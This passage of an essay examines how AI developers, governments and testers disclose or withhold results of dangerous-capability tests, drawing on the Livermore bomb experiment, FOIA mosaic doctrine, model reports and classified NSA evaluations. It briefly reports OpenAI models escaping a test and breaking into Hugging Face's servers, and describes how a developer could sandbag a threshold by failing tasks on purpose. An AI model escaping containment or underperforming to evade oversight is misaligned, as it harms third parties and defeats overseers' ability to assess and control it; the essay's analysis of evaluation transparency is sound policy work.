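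They submitted their final design in December 1966. The project had taken about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other paperwork. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test. According to Dobson, Frank told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as large as the Hiroshima explosion.

This was a design on paper. The laboratory had deliberately excluded manufacturing and obtaining nuclear material, which is still the biggest barrier to making a bomb. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

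The experiment closely resembles the unaided half of a modern uplift test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The Livermore physicists were like the internet-only group, except that they were far from novices and had years rather than the 13 hours allowed for the longest biology tasks. Their success shows why the comparison group matters. If talented people can do something in three years without help, a test that records only whether they succeed will show no uplift, even if a model cuts the three years to three weeks.

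For a long time, the public could learn that the physicists had succeeded using only public sources, but nearly every other detail was secret. What the public knew was true, but someone who knew nothing else might conclude that anyone with access to a library could make a bomb.

The summary report, first released in the 1990s, and the later release of the 1969 report do much to correct that impression. Government reviewers removed most of the design, the main conclusions and the list of publications the physicists used. They left in the task, the ground rules, the physicists' training and the time they took. Readers can therefore see how demanding the test was without learning how to repeat the work.

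Readers can still infer some of what was removed. In the 1969 report, the reviewers left in many of the audiences' questions but blanked out the answers. One question was what the physicists would now tell their spies to steal. The summary mentions "possible security leak[s]" that the physicists had found at the laboratory and in published work, but not what these were. The reviewers were also inconsistent, withholding from the 1969 report which of two basic types of bomb the physicists chose, and why, although the summary discloses both. The National Security Archive has appealed against the cuts, partly because the government may have withheld facts it had already released.

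### The mosaic argument

Every publication on the physicists' list was already public, but the reviewers withheld the whole list. They were probably right to, because the physicists had spent years searching the open literature, and releasing the list would have given their selection to anyone who asked for it.

Facts that are harmless alone can become harmful together, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. The US government often relies on this theory when people request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Around 1980 the FBI ran a test called Operation Mosaic on documents it had already released. According to MuckRock's *Operation Mosaic*, a request for the records of that test, the FBI concluded that innocuous facts could be combined to reveal an informant's identity or details of an investigation. In a case summarized by the Justice Department, a lower court had allowed the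 government to withhold only names, addresses and phone numbers. A federal appeals court reversed that decision because the files covered so few incidents and people that anyone familiar with the events could still have identified the informant.

In 2005 David Pozen, then a student at Yale Law School, published a detailed criticism of how agencies use the mosaic theory. In the abstract, reprinted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies apply it in ways nobody can disprove, because they only have to suggest that some unknown adversary might combine a fact with others in some unknown way. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen said this could apply to "pretty much anything". His worst example was a case where the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings without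 examining what each might reveal. The judges accepted the argument but said they could not see the mosaic themselves.

Pozen knew of only one freedom of information case that the government had lost after making the argument. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on how often the FBI used a type of search warrant that it did not have to disclose immediately. The government replied that adversaries could adapt if they knew the pattern. The court examined the claim for itself and ordered the release.

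Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually bring it up to win an argument. An AI developer could use it to justify withholding the number of people in a trial, or even that the trial took place. A fair reply, based on the sum about the locks, is that the developer should be able to tell at least an outside reviewer which other facts an attacker could combine with the number and what the attacker could then rule out. If it cannot, the public has little reason to accept the claim.

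Members of the public can also piece together information from separate records. When the researcher Ryan Shapiro asked the FBI for records about Operation Mosaic, it told him that some of his searches had found no matches. But the FBI had also given him a worksheet on which its staff had initially marked 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), an appeals court found that the FBI had not adequately explained what had happened to those files and sent the case back to the lower court.

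### When an AI report drops a test

Developers publish similar reports for successive models, and anyone can compare them. Suppose a company has reported the same eight tests for every model, but its newest report has only seven. The company may have left out the eighth test because it had become too easy to be useful, or because the result was alarming.

How much readers should infer from a missing test result depends on how often a company drops tests for ordinary reasons. Suppose it has 100 new models, 10 of which have a dangerous ability that one test would reveal. The company always hides that result, and it also drops the test for 9 of the 90 harmless models because the test is expensive or outdated. Readers then see 19 gaps, 10 of which conceal a dangerous model, so a gap raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 53 percent. If the company instead dropped the test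 for 45 of the harmless models, a gap would indicate a dangerous model only 18 percent of the time.

The company could prevent this inference by deciding before each test whether to publish the result. Readers could then infer nothing about the outcome from a gap, and their suspicion would stay at 10 percent. But the public would learn nothing about the danger either, so the company would need to show the result to somebody else who could act on it.

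Readers faced the same puzzle after 1945. Smyth had written that the radioactive by-products of a reactor might make a large area uninhabitable, but officials then hardly mentioned the subject. TIME's *Science* column reported that the physicist Louis Ridenour wondered whether radioactive weapons were ineffective, or so deadly that governments had suppressed all discussion of them.

A visible mark would show attackers where to look, but a company that silently drops a test should not expect to hide the gap from them. They can save old reports, just as the Soviet translators kept old editions. The company will mostly hide the gap from ordinary readers, who do not compare versions. Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) makes the related point that people cannot easily request public records they do not know exist. A "result withheld" note at least lets a journalist or legislator ask why.

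Hiding the subject of a test is often less important than hiding the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 people used either Reflection's model or a Chinese one to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection refers to the virus only as "a single high harm pathogen". Readers can rule out bacteria and toxins. They can also guess that the virus is well known, since the company wanted an example that would convince as many people as possible. But even if they identified the virus, they would not learn from its name how to make it.

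### Knowing that something is possible

A rival gets some help from the main finding itself. The Livermore physicists were far less experienced than the scientists of the wartime project, but they thought they had "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built" and of two decades of published physics. The wartime scientists had not been sure that a bomb would work. The experiment cannot show how much each advantage contributed.

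When the Smyth Report came out, the world already knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. The report revealed which methods of making the material had worked. Groves thought rivals would soon learn this from the newspapers anyway, and worried more about the details. His critics thought the methods were more important to hide, because a country that knows the right one will figure out the details as it goes. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist, later sided with the critics, calling the information "invaluable for any country launching into atomic work". But he still believed that publication had been wise on balance, since total silence would have led to leaks.

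An AI developer faces a similar choice when a model finds a new kind of attack. If the developer announces that the attack exists, rivals learn that there is something to find, and defenders learn that they need to prepare for it. If the developer also describes the general approach that worked, rivals can skip the approaches that failed, even if the report contains no usable instructions. Defenders may need to know the approach too, but the developer can tell them privately.

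## What do AI developers publish about dangerous capabilities?

Most large AI developers publish a model report when they release a new model. The longer ones contain a great deal about weapons and hacking, including test scores, expert opinions and admissions of doubt. But developers differ in what they leave out, and readers often cannot tell why.

### Anthropic on biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, which runs to more than 200 pages, covers one underlying model released in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly. Anthropic ran its biological tests on Mythos. For some of them, it used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals had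 lowered the scores. Anthropic discloses these choices, which matters because testing only the filtered model could make it look much less dangerous than it would be once someone got around the filters.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

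| Test | What Anthropic reports | What it blurs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87; it counts anything above 0.80 as notable | The pathogens and the steps |
| Virology questions with images | A score of 0.58; experts averaged 0.221 | A sample question |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | The pathogens; describes the criteria only in groups |
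| Ratings by biologists who planned attacks with the model | Median uplift of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 | The attack plans |

Readers lose little from most of these omissions, since they don't need the name of a virus to understand that the model succeeded with one pathogen in ten. Anthropic also published the full rating scale, on which 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist while a third gave it 0, but does not explain why they differed so much.

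In one exercise, the task was to design a defense instead of a weapon. Five biologists, each paired with an expert on AI models, had 16 hours to plan a response to an imaginary engineered strain of a crop fungus. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But there were only five teams, and a model that helps people design a defense may be less useful for designing a weapon. Anthropic could name the fungus because the task was to protect crops.

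Anthropic states its conclusion more firmly in the summary than in the chapter. In the summary it writes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", but in the chapter it calls the question difficult to answer with full confidence and concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold. The Iraq white paper's key judgments lost caveats in much the same way, although Anthropic's change makes its own product look more dangerous, and its summary does mention "some uncertainty". Still, someone who reads only the summary will think Anthropic found that the model has these capabilities, when the judgment was a precaution.

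Anthropic handles changes to its tests well. It doubts that a high score on its DNA screening test means the DNA would work, so it announced that it would drop the test from future cards, but it published the latest result anyway. The announcement lets readers know why the test will be missing. Anthropic also updated the software for the virology questions and published two older models' scores under both versions. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. The update reversed their order, which shows that a difference of a few hundredths doesn't mean much.

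Anthropic says less about what would have changed its mind on new weapons. It lists the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment and a lack of original ideas, but these are hard to turn into a score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained about this when the next card appeared in November. By then no plan in a similar exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and he asked what higher score would have crossed the threshold. He agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, which makes his complaint more persuasive. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that did cross the threshold.

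Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together, with visible redactions. The contents list of an earlier report includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]" but doesn't indicate what the appendix was about. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that the filters had been off for 11 months and downgraded a verdict it had published in February. So Anthropic does not cut everything that embarrasses it, but this doesn't show what the redacted parts contain.

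### OpenAI on cyberattacks

In the summary of its September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as having the strongest cyber abilities of any models it has released. This ranks them against older models but does not tell an outsider what they could break into. OpenAI uses an absolute scale. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
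- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first warned that it "cannot rule out" the "Critical" level for its next model, and wrote that it had reached that conclusion the night before. In September, OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the level. The early warning contained nothing an attacker could use directly, and it gave defenders of computer systems some time to prepare. The rating is fairly imprecise, since "Critical" does not show which of the level's two conditions the model met.

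OpenAI also keeps a dated list of changes to its card. On September 22, for example, it noted that it had updated some tests of the model's behavior and added Astra's results on the new versions. By contrast, readers of the Smyth Report had to compare two editions to learn that a sentence had been removed.

A short public summary can still give the wrong impression. In its overview of Astra, OpenAI says the model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The next sentence explains that this means safer than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when people make difficult requests. Someone who skims the headings could conclude that the most capable hacking model OpenAI had released was also its least dangerous.

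### A checklist for model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed a standard for these reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give to a model and then score. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

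- **Relevance:** what danger the test concerns, what score would confirm or rule out that danger, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are and of what type, how the testers wrote the scoring rules, who or what graded the answers, and whether graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what they did to get its best performance.
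- **Results:** typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison:** how well people did on the same test and who they were, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, a forecast for the near future, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

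STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself. A developer could score very well with a weak ten-question quiz if it described the quiz fully, though readers could at least see that the quiz was weak. This is a limitation, but a sensible one for a young field in which experts still disagree about what makes a good test. Medical journals have long used a similar checklist, CONSORT, for clinical trials.

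McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave sensitive details out of the report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report. The statement has to come from the reviewers themselves, or readers may get a false account of official approval, as they did in the botulinum case.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three had helped to write the checklist, so they were grading by their own standard, but they sent their judgments to the companies and considered objections before finishing.

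No report did very well. The Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 for its own. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory procedures but only 8 of 22 for one on long biological questions. But the companies had different strengths. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the standard fully or in part, so each company could have improved its report a lot just by copying the others.

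All three reports met none of the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion.

Some of the gaps changed what readers would have concluded. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. On one virology test, the comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who took a harder version than the model did.

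The o3 report included a correct score that could mislead readers. On an easier version of that virology test, with one right answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its harder version, where they had to pick out every right answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI could hardly have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which SecureBio published only after the o3 report came out, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier version might no longer distinguish between strong models.

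In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic described a private 33-question test of "bioweapons knowledge". Readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. One sample question with the pathogen's name blanked out would have shown which.

These scores describe practice before STREAM existed, and model reports have changed since. The Mythos 5.1 card includes expert averages, margins of error and the chemists' disagreement. It does less to fill the three gaps that the 2025 reports shared. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for the virology tests instead of printing a sample, and Mowshowitz complains that the card doesn't state what would change the conclusion. Outsiders can still use what Anthropic publishes. MCNAIR reviewed the judgment that Mythos 5.1 could not replace top weapons specialists, and traced the newest automated test behind that judgment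 to a card from May 2026.

### Which details the industry would keep secret

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers. An asterisk marks items that may move to another tier depending on the result.

| Who may see it | Items |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Research question; field of biology; general methods; full methods for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
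| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full accounts of how an attack might happen\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
| Only those responsible for preventing harm, such as the developer and sometimes a government | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

The public tier includes one sample question from each benchmark, with the dangerous parts blanked out, and the performance of any human participants. Publishing these details would have fixed two of the problems in the spring 2025 reports. The forum also suggests that a developer could share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Paul Keim wanted a similar time limit on secrecy about the botulinum toxin.

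The asterisks are more troubling. They mark 8 of the 18 items, including the main findings, and the forum advises teams to consider the outcome before deciding what to disclose. Sometimes this is unavoidable, because a tester cannot know in advance that a routine exercise will uncover a dangerous flaw. But when disclosure depends on the outcome, readers have reason to suspect a developer that says nothing, much as they would if it dropped a test, and a developer could use the rule to hide a result that is merely embarrassing.

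The forum reports that some experts think a developer should be more open when it claims that its model cannot do something dangerous. This seems right, because an attacker gains little from learning how a model failed, while the public relies on the claim and needs a way to check it.

The forum's members disagreed about elicitation. Many experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, as STREAM recommends, but others feared that this would teach people how to misuse the model. The forum therefore placed these details in the middle tier and suggested that developers could still publish general principles or the number of hours they had spent on elicitation.

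Outside testers need rules too, because developers often see their reports before publication. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, lets developers ask it to remove confidential business information, but doesn't allow cuts meant to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. When SecureBio cuts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. To decide what is too dangerous to publish, it uses an existing list of hazardous material or consults people from universities, civil society and government.

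Other arrangements have given developers more control. When METR, another testing organization, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic cut nothing from it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report.

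### A government's combined results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of these test results, covering models released up to October 2025. The institute chose to plot the best scores over time rather than compare particular models or developers. It also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

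AISI can combine results to reach conclusions that no single company could. It found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, and found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. The length of the hacking tasks they could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. These figures help a government or a hospital decide how quickly to improve its defenses, without helping anyone attack a computer.

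AISI usually gives readers enough to interpret its numbers. For instance, it reports that models beat experts with PhDs by up to 60 percent on open-ended biology questions, and it gives the experts' average score, 38 percent, so readers can work out that the best model scored about 61 percent. But for the virus-recovery trial, it gives an odds ratio of 4.7 and a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 without either group's success rate, which readers would need to interpret the ratio.

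Leaving out the names of models also makes it harder for customers to compare safeguards. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around one model's safeguards as they did for another model released six months earlier. The names would help a hospital choose between the two, but they would also help an attacker. The omission benefits the developer of the model with weaker safeguards, although AISI's stated aim was only to show general trends.

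### What the law lets developers cut

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They may redact information as needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

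The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives the public some protection against a summary that contradicts the full results. But SB 53 does not require the developer to send the full report to a regulator, so it may go unread for five years unless somebody investigates.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule in its RAISE Act, which would have let state officials request a developer's safety protocol and receive it with redactions only where federal law required them. The state then amended the act to bring it closer to California's, and the two laws' rules on redaction now appear to be much the same. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

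The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign give their model reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and may redact them only where national security law requires it. They must keep their records for at least 10 years. Developers have to publish a public summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code does not require them to mark or explain these cuts.

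Suppose a developer redacts its whole account of elicitation, citing "trade secrets and public safety". In California, readers would at least learn that the section existed and roughly what it was about. In Europe, officials could read the section, but the public might never hear of it. Ordinary readers in either place couldn't tell how much of the section was dangerous.

### Danger, business and spoiled tests

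Another reason for developers to keep test questions secret is that later models may learn the answers in training if the questions appear online, and a high score would then mean very little. To check for leaks, SecureBio keeps some of its questions within the organization and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. The risk of leaks is a good reason to withhold a whole test but a poor one to withhold a single sample question, since testers lose almost nothing by publishing it.

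Safety and business reasons for secrecy are harder to separate. The Frontier Model Forum cites both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons for keeping training data private. It also allows developers to withhold detailed test methods that are too sensitive or proprietary. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because they could help attackers or because they are commercially valuable. Both explanations are reasonable, and a developer may have spent months learning how to get the best results from its model. But readers can't tell from the omission alone which reason mattered.

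McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that hid or distorted safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show why a company's own account is not enough when the company holds all the evidence and profits from a favorable interpretation, though they don't show that AI developers are hiding or distorting evidence.

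The omissions in the 2025 reports are better evidence, because some of the missing information was not secret. Researchers had already published the expert scores that were missing from the Gemini report, so including them would not have helped an attacker or a competitor. Google may not have thought to include them. Whatever the reason, developers could fill many of the gaps in their reports without first settling which secrets are legitimate.

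## What can the public learn from classified AI testing?

Developers' reports have gaps, but anyone can read them. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to measure AI models' hacking abilities through a classified process. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create the tests and set a threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have reached it, after consulting other officials.

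The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", the organizations that get early access. Officials help choose those partners. The order rules out a mandatory license for new models and sets no budget for the program.

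The order doesn't require the agencies to tell the public anything. They are to share assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order doesn't specify which researchers or what counts as appropriate. It also doesn't require an unclassified summary, a report to Congress or notice that the NSA has designated a model. However, it classifies only the testing process, not the list of covered models, so officials could probably publish the list without a new order.

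On the day of the signing, Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objecting that a developer that declines the program still cannot refuse the label, which depends on a test it can neither see nor contest. Koopman is right that there is no appeal, since the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The label carries no legal penalty. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide with 90 minutes' notice, and it did not lift the controls until June 30. After that, a developer could reasonably doubt that the rest of the system was voluntary.

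### What officials have disclosed

On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and acknowledged that it was unclassified, but would not describe it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through a draft the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, criticized the "secret, voluntary rules".

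The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, was a little more open at a conference that summer. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* quotes him as saying, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies or disclose whether any had let the NSA use an unreleased model. The same article cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos, both to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA is well qualified to judge a hacking tool because it breaks into networks itself, but it also has a reason not to disclose abilities it hopes to use.

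Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework in August and sued them on September 1. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text, the terms for companies, the names of participants and the legal authority for the program, but not the classified tests or thresholds. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argued that an administration with a record of punishing and rewarding companies should not choose in secret which of them may release products.

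Within two weeks the White House science office had produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The group then narrowed its request. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on October 30 the government withheld all 60 pages of the remaining records.

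The government had to supply an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) highlights one entry, a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it on the grounds that it was classified, that another law required secrecy, and that it was part of internal deliberations. The claim that it was classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the framework later or the remark was careless. The claim about internal deliberations is also surprising, because officials had discussed the framework with companies, though the withheld copy may be an internal draft.

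The public has learned more from a leak than from the lawsuit. On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei did not name the models or explain what was wrong with them. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June may be one of these cases. "Rejected" may also mean only that officials asked a developer to wait and it agreed, since the order gives them no power to block a release. The public can't tell whether developers held models back because they had failed a sound test, which would mean the system is working, or officials vetoed models without legal authority, which would be a scandal.

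### Public reports on Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published detailed test results before and after the order. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

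By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, ExecutiveGov reported. NIST lists only a handful of them among its publications, so the public already lacked most of the government's results before the order.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The ban was either brief or partial, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, is dated July 8. Two weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint report on a third Chinese model. All the model evaluations NIST has listed since the ban are of Chinese models.

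These reports still contain information about American models, because CAISI uses them for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives these scores on two hacking tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps toward a working attack on known browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |

CAISI published margins of error and disclosed that it had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers warned that the network had no active defenders and contained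 a deliberate route for the attacker. Someone who runs a poorly protected network could learn from these results that they should improve its security soon.

Readers can also catch inconsistencies in published scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on the browser test in the first report and 24 percent in the second. The second report does not explain the change, which is small and may come from a different setup. Nobody outside the government would know if the NSA's secret scores shifted in the same way.

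The NSA's program leaves out open-weight models, while CAISI's recent reports are mostly about them. This division makes some sense, since hiding the government's results would achieve little when anyone can download an open-weight model and test its hacking abilities. But it leaves Americans with a careful official account of Chinese models' hacking abilities and only incidental figures for the more capable American ones.

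### Test questions, thresholds and results

Officials could have good reasons to hide a test's contents but not its result, so the arguments for hiding each need to be assessed separately.

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions. A realistic hacking test may include flaws that nobody has fixed, or techniques the NSA uses against foreign networks. Questions that leak can also end up in a model's training data. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a public programming test but by 19 on one that CAISI had kept private. The wider gap is what one would expect if GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions, though it doesn't prove that it had.

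Even so, testers can often describe a test without giving it away. The browser test in the table is public and uses 41 flaws that the browser's engineers have already fixed. CAISI also keeps a private set of 30 malicious requests, but it has published their number, the kinds of attack they cover and how it scores the answers. The NSA could presumably do the same for at least some of its tests.

The better argument for hiding the threshold is that a foreign government could learn from it what the NSA thinks American defenses can withstand. Officials might also want to stop developers from gaming the threshold, but this is a weaker reason. If a developer knew that models scoring 50 or more were covered, it could train its model to score 49 or submit a version that fails a few tasks on purpose. But it would need to know the questions to do this precisely, so publishing the threshold would help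 it much less if the questions stayed secret. The order also lets the agencies share assessments with developers, so the companies best placed to game the threshold may be the first to learn what it is.

A secret threshold makes it very hard to check whether officials treat companies equally. In the table, a cutoff of 50 on the browser test would cover only Mythos Preview, while a cutoff of 70 on the hacking challenges would cover only GPT-5.5. The choice of test could therefore determine which company has to deal with the government, even if every score is accurate.

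Chance also affects whether a model passes a threshold. CAISI's scores on the hacking challenges have a standard error of about 3 points, so if a model scores 52 and the threshold is 50, there is roughly a one in four chance that its true ability is below the threshold. The NSA could disclose how it handles such close cases, or describe the abilities it considers dangerous, as OpenAI does for its "Critical" level, without publishing any numbers.

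The result is the hardest of the three to justify hiding once a model is on sale. OpenAI itself announced GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating, and CAISI published Mythos Preview's scores even though Anthropic had restricted access to that model. But announcing a result for an unreleased model could tell foreign spies which company to steal from. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China would steal the labs' work on the mathematics behind encryption. That risk justifies delaying publication until the developer releases or abandons the model, but not permanently withholding how many models the government has turned down.

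Protect Democracy points out that companies have been more open about an actual attack. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups had published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was describing a break-in that had already happened, not an ability that attackers might still seek out. But researchers trying to prevent another escape like this can't find out whether the government tests for it.

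### Proposed remedies

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers have the secure buildings and staff for classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

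Outside reviewers with clearances could probably find the kind of errors the National Research Council found in the secret bioterrorism model. But the proposed review centers work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the agency they were checking. Their findings might also stay classified, so their reviews would make the tests more reliable without necessarily telling the public more about them.

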